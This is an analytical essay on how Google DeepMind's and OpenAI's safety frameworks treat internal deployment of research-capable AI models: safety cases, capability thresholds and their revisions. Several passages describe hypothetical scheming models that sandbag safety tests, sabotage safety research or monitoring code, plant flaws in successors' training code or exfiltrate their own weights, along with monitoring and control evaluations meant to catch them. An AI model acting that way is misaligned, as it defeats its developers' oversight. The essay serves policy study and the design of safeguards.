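# Safety cases for internal use of AI models in Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's safety frameworks

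## What internal deployment is, and why it might need a safety case

Google DeepMind and OpenAI are two of the companies that build the world's most capable AI models. Each has published rules for handling severe risks from its own models, Google DeepMind in its Frontier Safety Framework and OpenAI in its Preparedness Framework. Both companies wrote their first versions mainly with public release in mind, but have since turned to the earlier stage when their own engineers and researchers start working with a new model, possibly to build the next one.

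People in the field call such models frontier models. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines the term relative to Google's other models, as a broadly capable model whose general abilities come near or exceed theirs. The core of any such model is its weights, a very large file of numbers set during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model and may be able to remove its safeguards, so the companies' rules cover security as well as behaviour.

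Internal deployment is the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems, before release or without any release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines it similarly as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and kept its speech model Voice Engine inside the company for over a year.

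Before releasing a model publicly, a developer tests it, trains it to refuse harmful requests and usually publishes something about its abilities. None of that has to happen before staff begin using it. Stix and colleagues point out that researchers already work with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. An internal model's users may themselves be AI systems. The model may also have far wider permissions than a public chatbot. It might read the company's research code, run experiments on its computers, or edit the software that trains and monitors other models.

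In April 2025 much of this was guesswork, as Apollo admitted, because outsiders could not see how the companies used their models. OpenAI has since confirmed part of this. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and on training runs for its most advanced models. OpenAI considered these the riskiest workloads because they can combine advanced abilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks.

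### How internal use could cause harm

Internal deployment is most worrying when the model is used for AI research. The three main concerns are tampering by the model, theft of its weights, and progress too fast for anyone to oversee.

Tampering starts from misalignment, the gap between the goals a model ends up with and the ones its developers intended. Training may reward the wrong behaviour, or a model may behave well in training but differently in new conditions. Stix and colleagues are most concerned about scheming, in which a model pursues unintended goals covertly and strategically. A scheming model could deliberately underperform in a safety test so that the company applies weaker safeguards. It could also sabotage safety research or weaken the monitoring code that engineers asked it to maintain. If it writes training code for its successor, a flaw it plants there could outlast it,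 and the successor might then take on even more of the research.

Researchers have seen clumsy versions of scheming in controlled experiments, but it is much harder to know how often scheming would occur in ordinary work. OpenAI's experience in 2026 supports a more modest claim, that tests before deployment can miss problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in ways that the existing evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access while it built new evaluations and closer monitoring. An unwanted action by a persistent model is very different from a covert plan, but staff found the problem by using the model, so they were the first people exposed to it.

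Google DeepMind reasons that someone who stole the weights of a model that can do AI research could use it to build more powerful models and develop other dangerous abilities. If the model could fully automate research, anyone with the weights and enough computing power might do this quickly. Until models reach that level, the company expects most of the speed-up in research to come from systems of models built into its own workflows, so the weights alone would be less useful to an outsider. That seems right, though a well-equipped rival could build such workflows too.

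A model can be stolen from storage even when nobody is using it. Internal use adds to the danger because more people and programs need access, and any of them could misuse that access. The model might also copy its own weights out of the company, which Google DeepMind's security measures are partly meant to address.

The remaining danger is that AI progress could speed up as AI systems do more of the work of improving AI, since each improvement helps to produce the next. This could happen even if no model is stolen or misaligned. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called the extreme form of this an intelligence explosion and warned that a burst of gains "could outstrip our ability to anticipate and react to them." Human code review is an obvious weak point, since models can write code faster than people can read it. For a decade governments could follow AI progress from public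 results, but Stix and colleagues argue that they would lose this ability if the fastest progress happened inside a company. Faster progress also makes tampering and theft worse, because it leaves less time to notice them before the next model arrives.

### What a safety case adds

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence and open to review, that a system's risk is acceptable for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Other fields, including aerospace, car making and healthcare, have since adopted it. Safety cases belong to a style of regulation in which the authority sets a goal and the operator has to show how its particular system meets it. Older rules prescribed the same measures for everyone.

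The document contains claims, evidence, and arguments. A claim states what is supposed to be true, such as "this reactor can be shut down safely after a power failure." Evidence is whatever supports the claim, such as test results, design records, and operating data. An argument explains why the evidence is enough to support the claim.

An invented example shows what the argument contributes. Suppose a company wants its engineers to use a coding agent, a model that writes and runs code with little supervision, on the software that will train its next model. The company might argue as follows:

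- **Main claim:** the risk that the agent gets sabotaged code into the training software is acceptably low.
  - **Access claim:** the agent can change the training software only by submitting code for review. *Evidence:* the permission records for the agent's account, and a report from a security team that spent two weeks looking for another route and found none.
  - **Review claim:** the review catches sabotage reliably enough. *Evidence:* a trial in which staff hid sabotage in 200 submissions and the reviewers caught 196.

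The argument is that sabotage needs a route into the software, that only one route exists, and that the company guards it well. Setting out the case this way is valuable mostly because it makes the case easy to challenge. One reviewer can ask how much damage the four missed submissions would have done. Another might doubt that sabotage written by staff resembles what a capable model would write.

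A list of test results, by contrast, might include the same 196 out of 200 alongside a refusal rate and a score on a hacking benchmark, but a reader could not tell what any of the numbers was for. If an engineer then gave the agent an administrator's password, none of those numbers would change. In the safety case, however, the access claim would fail. The main claim would fail too, because the agent could bypass the review and the 98 per cent catch rate would no longer protect the training software.

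Safety engineers make a similar point about aircraft. Feakins and colleagues write that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that tests such as firing birds at it are one step among many. They think AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without enough of the method. In their view, much of the work on AI safety cases argues that a model is safe because its developer looked for problems at deployment and found none. They also found one published sketch that links the evidence directly to a claim about cyberattacks, with no argument connecting the two.

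This criticism matters more for internal use, because staff can start working with a model before its safeguards are in place. A safety case written just before public release comes too late for them. Feakins and colleagues want work on the case to begin with development and revisions to continue until the system is retired.

A more basic objection is that safety cases encourage people to defend a conclusion they have already reached. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that they harm developers' thinking, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Safety engineers know the problem well and call the result "paper safety", a document that exists to rubber-stamp a decision. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way to gather evidence about risk during development. Their reply depends on somebody being willing to reject a bad case, which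 is harder to assume inside a company, where no customer or regulator is waiting for the document.

### The two frameworks

Google DeepMind has published four versions of its framework. OpenAI has published a trial version and a full update, and in August 2026 it announced that it would revise the framework again.

| Date | Framework | Version | Main point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Beta | First version |
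| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | 1.0 | First version |
| 4 February 2025 | Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | 2.0 | Adds an approach to models that might deceive their developers |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | 2 | Makes AI self-improvement a risk category of its own |
| 22 September 2025 | Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | 3.0 | Extends safety case reviews to some internal deployments |
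| 17 April 2026 | Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1 | Adds lower thresholds for less extreme harm |
| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Revision announced | Will bring safeguards in training and deployment together |

The early versions of the frameworks were poorly suited to internal use. OpenAI's 2023 beta defined deployment as releasing a technology "for external impact", so a model used only by OpenAI's staff did not count as deployed. Three of its four risk categories (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and persuasion) dealt mainly with what people might do with a model. The fourth, model autonomy, included AI research and a model's ability to copy itself out of the company. OpenAI also promised to stop developing models, including internal ones, but only if their risk stayed at the highest level after safeguards.

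Google DeepMind went further in treating risk as a matter of bad actors. In version 1.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from 2024, even the section on machine-learning research concerned "the misuse of models capable of accelerating the rate of AI progress." The company feared that a badly managed model would help malicious people build powerful AI of their own. The *Frontier Safety Framework* left misaligned AI to future work. It mentioned internal use briefly, in the stricter levels of a list of possible safeguards, where it suggested automated monitoring of large internal deployments and, at the top level, tight restrictions on use by staff.

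### Apollo Research's case for governing internal use

*AI Behind Closed Doors* appeared in April 2025, the same month as version 2 of OpenAI's framework. It mainly argues that a model able to do AI researchers' work may be worth more inside the company than on the market, because researchers are the company's scarcest and most expensive labour. Selling access would also help competitors. Stix and colleagues concluded that companies might keep their best models to themselves for longer, perhaps for good, while the rules continued to focus on public release. They also warned that a small group with sole use of a very capable system could gather power without anyone outside knowing.

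They looked at other industries for comparison. Organisations that handle dangerous biological agents, new chemicals or new pesticides face risk assessments and limits on internal access, so control before sale is hardly a novel idea. The authors asked AI companies for five things:

- coverage of internal deployment in their safety frameworks, with tests for scheming before internal use and measures to control it
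- rules on which staff may use a model, and for what
- an oversight board, with a technical team to enforce its decisions
- disclosure of key safety information to selected staff and government agencies
- emergency plans drawn up with governments

The paper's claim that governance of internal deployment "appears absent" was a little too strong, given OpenAI's promise about the highest risk level and Google DeepMind's suggestions on monitoring. Its evidence that companies were holding models back was also thin, a handful of examples from public statements and press reports. But there was a gap in the rules, and both companies have since moved to fill it. In September 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind would extend its safety case reviews to large internal deployments of models with advanced research abilities. By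 November 2026, according to *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI was treating research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, each with its own safeguards.

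## Which research abilities set off the rules

Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each set two thresholds for AI research, a lower one for models that speed it up and a higher one for models that can do it without people. The companies' rules for such models apply once a model crosses a threshold, so the definitions matter. Some describe what a model can do, which a company can test before its staff start using the model, while others describe the effect a model has had, which nobody can measure until people have worked with it for a while.

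### Google DeepMind's two thresholds

Google DeepMind's thresholds are its Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) for machine-learning research and development (ML R&D). The lower level covers accelerating research, and the higher one covers automating it.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) gave the example of a model that could triple the speed of algorithmic progress, which means finding better methods of building AI rather than using more computing power. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) instead gave the example of doubling the speed of AI progress as a whole. Google DeepMind removed the number in version 3.0 and kept the new wording in version 3.1.

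| Version | Acceleration CCL | Automation CCL |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | "Could significantly accelerate AI research at a cutting-edge lab if deployed widely", for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress, or could speed up other research groups by a similar amount | "Could fully automate the AI R&D pipeline" for "a fraction of human labor costs", which might allow runaway growth in AI capabilities |
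| 2.0 (February 2025) | "Can or has been used to accelerate AI development", with the result that progress is "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" | "Can fully automate the AI R&D pipeline at a competitive cost", compared with people who have AI tools |
| 3.0 (September 2025) and 3.1 (April 2026) | "Has been used to accelerate AI development", with the result that progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | "Can fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that aims to improve AI capabilities, at "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs" |

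Both early figures were examples rather than hard limits. The change from three to two did not necessarily lower the bar, because the first figure applies to algorithmic progress and the second to total AI progress. If better algorithms normally supply half of AI progress and extra computing power supplies the other half, a model that triples the algorithmic half alone would raise total progress to (3 × 0.5) + 0.5 = 2 times its old rate. The two versions would then set the same threshold. If algorithms supply more than half, the tripling in version 1.0 is harder to reach than the later doubling.

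Removing the number and the dates made a bigger difference. "Historical rates" could mean the pace of 2020 to 2024, when AI did little of the work, or it could include more recent years, when AI was already helping. If the pace was 1 in the early period, rose to 1.6 in 2025 and 2026, and reaches 2 with a new model, it has doubled from the first baseline but grown by only a quarter from the second. Google's reviewers could reasonably call the same progress a substantial acceleration or a modest one, depending on which baseline they used.

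The automation CCL changed in less obvious ways. Version 1.0 described a model that was much cheaper than human researchers, but a model now only has to cost about the same, so expensive models come under the rule sooner. The CCL also now refers to "any team" instead of the whole research pipeline. This most naturally means that the model could replace whichever team one picks, though it could also mean that replacing one team is enough. Even on the first reading, a model might qualify without being able to decide which teams a laboratory needs or how their results fit together.

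In version 3.1, Google DeepMind added a lower threshold, the Stealth and Situational Awareness Tracked Capability Level (TCL), which does not depend on research ability. A model reaches it when it understands its circumstances and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control" without further safeguards. Versions 2.0 and 3.0 defined a CCL in almost the same words, but version 3.0 described that CCL as illustrative only. A model could reach the TCL, and come under some of Google's rules for internal use, before it had sped up any research.

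### When a model must already have been used

The most important change to the acceleration CCL is that it now depends on how a model has been used, not on what it could do. Version 1.0 covered a model that "could" accelerate research, and version 2.0 covered one that "can or has been used" to do so. Since version 3.0, the definition has covered only a model that "has been used" to accelerate research and has sped up AI progress as a result.

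This creates a timing problem. In version 3.1, Google promises a review before any high-risk internal deployment of a model that has reached an ML research CCL, and it lists automating AI research as an example. Suppose Google finishes training a model in January and its researchers start using it in February. By July, the company can see that progress has sped up substantially, in large part because of the model. The model has now reached the CCL, but the work that the review was supposed to precede began five months earlier.

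The next model makes the problem worse. In August the company has a more capable successor, but nobody has used it yet. Under a literal reading of the definition, the successor has not reached the acceleration CCL either, and the company's researchers could start the cycle again. A sensible reviewer would treat it as at least as risky as the model it replaces, but the definition doesn't require this.

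A threshold based on results does, however, avoid some false alarms. A model can do very well on coding tests and still barely change the pace of research, perhaps because the experiments are waiting for computers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes something similar in the company's own data. Its researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but the paper cautions that research has many bottlenecks and that overall progress will probably lag behind those measures. A results threshold would work well as a check on earlier judgements, but it is a poor trigger for the rules. Version 2.0 was better because either the ability or the result was enough to set them off.

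The automation CCL still uses the word "can", so Google can in principle test for it in advance. But a model might greatly speed up research long before it can replace a team.

### Google DeepMind's partial answer: alert thresholds

Google DeepMind tries to act before a model reaches a CCL. It runs early warning evaluations, which are tests of dangerous abilities meant to show how close a model is. In version 1.0, the company aimed to repeat them each time a model's effective compute grew sixfold and after every three months of fine-tuning. Effective compute measures training by counting better algorithms as well as more computation. The tests were supposed to leave a safety buffer so that a model would not reach the CCL before the next round.

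Version 2.0 introduced the name "alert threshold" for the warning level and replaced the fixed intervals with a promise to test regularly. By version 3.1, Google described alert thresholds as only "marginally earlier" than the CCLs. When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google examines the model more closely and draws up a response plan. It may also move the threshold if it concludes that the model is still far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable.

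When assessing a model's AI research abilities, Google can use data on its own progress as well as tests. With most dangers, outsiders may work much harder to draw out an ability than Google's testers did, so the tests have to be conservative. But Google does not expect anyone to work much harder than it does at using AI for AI research. If its own researchers are not getting much faster, the model probably cannot make anyone else much faster either. In version 3.0 of its framework, Google added that an alert threshold for research could be based on this kind of data instead of test scores.

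Whether that solves the timing problem depends on which evidence triggers the alert. If it is a test score, the company can get the alert before internal use begins. Data on the company's own pace comes from internal use, so an alert based on it has the same delay as the CCL, although it triggers at a lower threshold.

This delay matters when the pace of progress jumps. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Google sets the alert at 1.5 times the historical pace and regards 2 times as a substantial acceleration. If three successive models raise the pace to 1.2, 1.6 and 2.1 times, the second sets off the alert, and the company has time to prepare before it uses the third. But if the pace goes from 1.2 straight to 2.1, one model crosses both levels, and the company learns of both at the same time. A backward-looking alert therefore works when progress comes in small steps, and the acceleration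 CCL exists because progress might start to come in larger ones.

### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's early definitions were easier to test in advance. Under the model autonomy category of its 2023 beta, OpenAI rated a model High if it could carry out open-ended, novel machine-learning tasks in the company's working code that were a significant step towards self-improvement, such as proposing a code change that would train a new model to be better at editing code. A model reached Critical if it could do AI research entirely by itself, for instance by finding and checking a way to double the efficiency of computing power. It also reached Critical if it could copy itself out of the company, or survive and replicate outside with very little human instruction.

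Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) separated self-improvement from these other abilities. The company explained that a hard-to-track acceleration of AI was a distinct risk and needed different tests. The new version also changed what the thresholds measure.

A model now reaches High when its impact is equivalent to giving each OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what the same researchers could do in 2024. Without a fixed year, the baseline would rise as people got used to better tools, and a series of small improvements might never reach the threshold. Google's version 2.0 included dates that provided a similar safeguard, but the company later removed them.

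Impact is hard to measure, though. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that by mid-August 2026 OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday. This figure measures effort, and a day of an agent's effort might achieve much more or much less than an engineer's day. Use was also very uneven. The median researcher spent over $600 a day on computing for agents, while those at the 90th percentile spent more than $7,000. A person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours.

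Under the 2025 definition of High, OpenAI could estimate a model's impact from tests or from a trial with a few researchers, because the definition does not require a company-wide speed-up or an impact that has already happened. The definition depends less on hindsight than Google's acceleration CCL, but the model's impact on "every" researcher will still be a guess until they have tried it.

Critical capability means that the model can recursively improve itself, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research. A model can qualify in either of two ways:

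- The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". OpenAI could in theory identify such an agent before using it for research.
- The lagging indicator is a large and lasting increase in the pace of progress. The model must cause "a generational model improvement" in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and OpenAI must be able to keep up that pace "sustainably for several months".

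The essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* largely dismisses the leading indicator. It points out that OpenAI attaches no test to the phrase, and argues that an agent better than the best human researchers would arrive too late to serve as a warning. The first objection is fair, but the second is weaker, since a company that recognised such an agent on its first day could still keep it away from the training code. Recognising it would be difficult, though, and without a good test OpenAI might have to wait for the lagging indicator.

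### How much progress the lagging indicator allows

OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from o1 to o3, two of its reasoning models. The company says such a step would take four weeks at five times the 2024 speed. That implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

The lagging indicator also requires the faster pace to last for several months, and OpenAI would keep producing new generations of models during that time. At five times the 2024 pace, a generation would take four weeks instead of 20. After T weeks, OpenAI would have gone through T ÷ 4 generations, as much progress as in 5T weeks at the 2024 pace.

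| Time at five times the 2024 pace | Generations of progress | Time needed at the 2024 pace |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 1 | 20 weeks |
| 3 months (13 weeks) | About 3 | 15 months |
| 6 months (26 weeks) | About 6½ | 30 months |

"Several months" could mean any of these lengths beyond the first. If it means three months, OpenAI would confirm that the threshold had been met after about three generations of models. If it means six, OpenAI would be on its seventh generation. The model that started the acceleration would be long out of date, and its successors would have been doing the research for most of that time.

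The essay estimates that about three years of progress would be made before confirmation, assuming that "several" months means six. That is slightly too high, since six months at five times the normal pace gives two and a half years of progress. But this calculation leaves out progress made while the pace was still climbing. If the pace rose steadily to five times normal over the previous six months, it would average three times normal and add 18 months of progress, for a total of four years in one calendar year. The essay also assumes that the pace stops rising at five times normal. It calls this a strong hypothesis and predicts that the pace would by default quickly reach 10 or 20 times normal, so three years may well be too low for a real acceleration.

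Measurement could cause more delay. The essay points out that OpenAI has not defined a generational improvement or said how to decide when two improvements are equivalent. Counting releases would not help, because companies can choose when to give a model a new version number. The essay also cites an estimate by Epoch, a research institute that tracks AI trends, of how quickly methods for a model's initial training become more efficient. The estimate ranges from 4.5 to 14.3 months, and the essay suggests that a fivefold acceleration might go undetected given such uncertainty. That seems overstated, because the range covers only a factor of about three. The point is stronger for later stages of training, which have produced many recent gains and are harder to measure well.

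OpenAI has started to publish figures that might help. Its *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) covers inputs such as agent use, the process of research, and outputs such as experiments and lines of code changed. The output figures are closer than agent use to what the lagging indicator measures, but they still cannot show whether a generation that once took 20 weeks now takes four.

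The essay proposes replacing the red line with a test under which OpenAI would stop when a model's time horizon, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR, passes two months. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Two months is roughly how long a good researcher needs to produce a paper for a leading machine-learning conference, according to the essay, which describes the number as somewhat arbitrary. The test's great advantage is that an evaluator could apply it to a model before the model did any research for the company. But tasks that take a person two months are expensive to create and mark, and success at half of them would not prove that AI progress had sped up.

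OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise its framework. It said only that the new version would better reflect what future models can do, and it did not offer a new self-improvement threshold.

### How each company decides that a model has crossed

Neither company has a formula for deciding from test results whether a model's abilities set off the rules. Google DeepMind combines its early warning evaluations with other evidence and calls this a critical capability assessment. Its testers give the model extra software and computing power to approximate the systems people will build with it. The company promises such an assessment before a new frontier model's first external deployment, but makes no equally specific promise for its first internal use. It does say it runs its wider risk process throughout development "as appropriate".

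Google does a lighter check on a model after each round of post-training, the stage that shapes the model's behaviour after its main training. It compares the new version with the last one it fully assessed, on measures such as size and general benchmark scores. If the new version has gained enough ability to undermine the earlier case for accepting its risks, Google does another full assessment.

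In the glossary of version 3.1, Google describes early warning evaluations as the most direct evidence of whether a model has reached a CCL. Although that makes sense for automation, where a test might show that a model can do a team's work, it makes little sense for the acceleration CCL, because a test cannot show that Google has used a model or that AI progress sped up as a result. The best evidence for that CCL is Google's own research data, which the company says it "may" use.

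OpenAI starts with scalable evaluations, which are automated tests that approximate the ability it cares about. Each has an indicative threshold, a score OpenAI chose in advance as a sign that a model may have crossed the real threshold for that ability. Testers try to get the model's best performance by using its strongest settings and a version that rarely refuses. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's ability, since people may later find better ways to use the model.

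If the scores leave doubt, OpenAI can order a deep dive, which may include work by human experts or a more expensive study by an outside organisation. OpenAI says the final decision rests on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Google similarly admits that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

Judgement can make a rule stricter as well as looser. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, says that some tests can help to rule out that a model has crossed a threshold but cannot prove that it has. When OpenAI could not rule out a crossing, it sometimes treated the model as though it had crossed. This is probably the best remedy for a threshold based on impact, because OpenAI can apply its safeguards before the impact appears. Google could do the same for its acceleration CCL. The practice helps OpenAI most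 at High, where the tests at least resemble the work of a research engineer. It is hard to see how a test could rule out several months of research at five times the normal speed.

The same document places self-improvement under loss of control, with tiers of its own. A model in the second tier has roughly the impact of a human expert doing long and complex tasks, and one in the top tier is better than the best experts at most complex projects. Both tiers also involve an ability to avoid detection, so they do not correspond exactly to High and Critical.

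### The thresholds in order

Ranking the two companies' research thresholds together takes some guesswork. OpenAI's High threshold is probably the lowest, because giving every researcher a good assistant might not speed up AI progress substantially if computing power is the bottleneck. Google's acceleration CCL requires a substantial speed-up. Its automation CCL goes further by requiring the model to replace the people, but the model only has to match a human team at a similar cost. OpenAI's Critical threshold is the most demanding, since it requires either superhuman ability or five times the pace of progress. The middle of the order is the least certain, because Google has not said how much acceleration is "substantial".

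| Threshold, from least to most demanding | Ability or effect required | When the company could establish it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Impact equal to a strong mid-career research engineer assisting every researcher, compared with 2024 | Before wide internal use, as an estimate from tests or a small trial |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration CCL | AI progress substantially faster than historical rates through use of the model | Only after the model has contributed to research |
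| Google DeepMind, automation CCL | Full automation of any Google team that works on AI capabilities, at about the same cost | Before internal use, if the tests are realistic enough |
| OpenAI, Critical | Fully automated AI research, shown by a superhuman research agent or by progress at five times the 2024 pace | Before internal use for the research agent; after several months for the faster pace |

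## How Google came to require a safety case before internal use

Google DeepMind mentioned safety cases in the first version of its framework, in May 2024, but the framework did not require one before any internal use until Google added that requirement in September 2025. Google rewrote the requirement in April 2026, changing which internal uses need a safety case first.

| Version | Wording on internal use of a model at an ML research CCL | What Google must have first |
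|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | "Automated monitoring and logging of large-scale internal deployments", as an example in a list of options | Nothing, because Google had not matched any option to these CCLs |
| 2.0 (February 2025) | None; the rule covers only "general availability deployment" | Nothing |
| 3.0 (September 2025) | "Large scale internal deployments" | An approved safety case |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | "High-risk internal deployments" | An accepted residual risk assessment, with a safety case to supplement it |

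### Version 1.0: a list of options

In version 1.0, Google DeepMind sorted its possible deployment safeguards into four levels, numbered 0 to 3. The safety case appeared at Level 2, where it had a narrower purpose than it does now. Google would use it to set a target for how robust the safeguards had to be to keep the number of incidents below a limit chosen in advance. Before deployment, a red team (testers who play the attacker) would check that the safeguards met the target. For instance, Google might conclude in the safety case that it could tolerate two serious incidents a year, and the red team would then have to show that the safeguards were robust enough to meet that limit.

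Level 2 also covered internal use. Google wanted some protection against staff inappropriately accessing a dangerous ability, and suggested monitoring large internal deployments. Level 3 called for "highly restricted and monitored internal use", though Google said that how to reach that level technically was an open research problem.

Google left the matching of CCLs to safeguard levels for future work, so it was unclear how to handle a model that could speed up AI research. A model that tripled the pace of algorithmic progress might have needed the ordinary industry filters of Level 1 or the near-total lockdown of Level 3. The firmest provision covered models that triggered the early warning tests before their safeguards were ready. In that case, Google "would put on hold further deployment or development", or else add protocols such as more precise tests.

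### Version 2.0: a safety case before public launch

In February 2025 Google replaced the four levels with a single process based on the old Level 2. It would develop safeguards, write a safety case, and deploy the model only after a corporate governance body approved the case. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) explained that all critical capabilities warranted this treatment. Google still classed ML research as a misuse risk, alongside weapons and cyberattacks, so models at either ML research CCL now needed a safety case.

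The safety case was now a firm requirement, but only before "general availability deployment", which Google DeepMind defined in a footnote as public deployment for production use "without the imposition of significant user or use restrictions." That left out internal use and restricted previews for selected customers. When Google dropped the four levels, it also dropped their lines about monitoring large internal deployments and restricting use by staff, so the framework covered internal use less than before.

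The omission made sense while Google was mainly worried about misuse by outsiders, because outsiders would gain access when the model was released or its weights were stolen, not when Google researchers used it at work.

Google did discuss another kind of safety case in version 2.0, in an exploratory section on deceptive alignment, its term for AI systems deliberately undermining human control. It expected developers to argue that a model was safe to deploy even if it was trying to undermine them. They could argue either that the model lacked the ability to do so or that automated monitoring would catch it. The second argument would need support from control evaluations, in which a red team tests whether the safeguards hold against a model trying to subvert them. These arguments suit internal use well, but Google described them as something it expected in the future and did not connect them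 to its ML research CCLs.

### Version 3.0: large internal deployments have to wait

In September 2025 Google moved ML research out of the misuse category and into its own section. Flynn and colleagues explained that a model at these levels might take actions nobody had directed, and that developers would probably build such models into their processes for making and deploying AI. Google DeepMind added in version 3.0 of the framework that these abilities might encourage companies to deploy models more widely, which raises the risk. Both documents describe dangers that could arise entirely within the company developing the model.

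The new rule covered "external deployments and large scale internal deployments" of a model at an ML research CCL. These deployments could go ahead only after Google's reviewers found the safety case for each CCL adequate. Google also tightened the rule for external use, since "external deployments" includes the restricted previews that version 2.0 had left out.

Five months earlier, Stix and colleagues had asked companies to cover internal deployment explicitly and to test for scheming before internal use. In version 3.0, Google explicitly covered internal deployment of its most research-capable models, but it only partly met the request on scheming. The safety case was to consider how likely misalignment was and whether the model could get round its safeguards, but Google did not require a particular test for scheming before staff used a model.

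Google did not define "large scale", which could refer to the number of employees using the model, the number of copies running, or the computing power used. The phrase also poorly matched the reasons Google gave. By Google's reasoning, a model that a small team has built into the training process is more dangerous than one that thousands of people ask about travel expenses. Google tied the safety case to the scale of internal use, but it tied optional monitoring to the stakes in version 3.0's illustrative section on misalignment, which suggested monitoring a model's written reasoning in "high-stakes internal deployments".

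### Version 3.1: from large to high-risk

In April 2026 Google DeepMind replaced "large scale" with "high-risk" in its safety framework. A new glossary defines high-risk internal deployments as releases to Google employees for "use cases with the potential to enable severe threat scenarios". Its two examples are building internal security infrastructure and automating ML research.

This new wording is probably the most important change in version 3.1 for internal use, but it was easy to miss. Google's change log lists six changes, including the new glossary, but not this one. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a detailed post by a member of the research organisation GovAI, also omits it from a list of what was new. The post notes that version 3.1 was the only version Google published without a press release.

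Google also made the safety case a supplementary document in version 3.1. In version 3.0, the assessment of the safeguards took the form of a safety case, which reviewers had to find adequate. In version 3.1, the main document is a residual risk assessment, which covers the risk left after safeguards, and a safety case supplements it if the model has reached a CCL. Google probably made this change because it was adding TCLs for less extreme harm and wanted a lighter document for them. One process now serves both kinds of threshold.

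Under version 3.0, a flaw in the safety case's argument was itself a reason to refuse, but under version 3.1 reviewers decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They could accept that risk for reasons outside the case, even if the case is weak. The change may make little difference if reviewers insist on a good case.

No version later than 3.1 had appeared by the autumn of 2026. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reported on 23 September that version 3.1 was still the newest Google DeepMind listed. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) still used version 3.1's CCL and TCL terms in its headings. Google promises to review the framework at least once a year, so the next review is due by April 2027. In version 3.0, it had promised to update the framework yearly.

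### One model under both versions

To illustrate the change of phrase, suppose Google has judged that a model has reached the acceleration CCL. Google first gives the model to 30 engineers, who let it design, launch and analyse training experiments with little supervision. Some months later, Google gives the model to all staff for drafting email.

| Use | Version 3.0 ("large scale") | Version 3.1 ("high-risk") |
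|---|---|---|
| 30 engineers automate training experiments | Probably no safety case, if scale means the number of users | Safety case, because automating ML research is one of Google's own examples |
| All staff draft email | Safety case, because the deployment is large on almost any measure | Probably no safety case, because the use is unlikely to enable a severe threat |

Under version 3.0, the engineers could start at once, and Google would write its safety case months later, for the email tool. By then the model would have helped to train other models, and any flaws it had planted would already be in them. Version 3.1 reverses both requirements, so Google would need a safety case before the engineers' work, which is riskier, but not for the email tool.

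The answers for version 3.0 depend on how one measures scale. If each engineer runs 100 copies of the model, 3,000 copies are running, and a reviewer could fairly call that a large deployment. Google could have kept the old phrase and defined it by computing power or the number of copies. That definition would have covered the engineers' use too, but it would still have required a safety case for the email tool.

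A rule about use is harder to apply in one respect than the old rule, under which a company could count its users before switching the model on. Uses are harder to track. An employee with an email assistant can paste in a page of training code and ask for improvements. If a thousand researchers did that every day, Google would be using the email tool for ML research without ever having decided to deploy it for that. The company could prevent this by restricting what the assistant can do or by monitoring what staff ask of it, but the framework has no rule for when a gradual change in use counts as a new deployment that needs its own review.

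It is also unclear how much automation counts. An engineer who asks a model for one plotting script has automated a small part of ML research, and Google surely doesn't mean to hold a review for that. The 30 engineers are well past any sensible threshold. A coding assistant that writes half of a research team's code while people run the experiments is much closer to the threshold, and most internal use is probably like this.

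### The current process, step by step

Google would have to complete the version 3.1 process before the 30 engineers could begin. The process starts with building safeguards, and Google DeepMind mentions limiting affordances (what the model can reach and do), monitoring with escalation, auditing, and alignment training. For the training experiments, the company might give the model an account that can start experiments but cannot edit the monitoring software. A second model could read everything the first one does and alert a person to anything suspicious.

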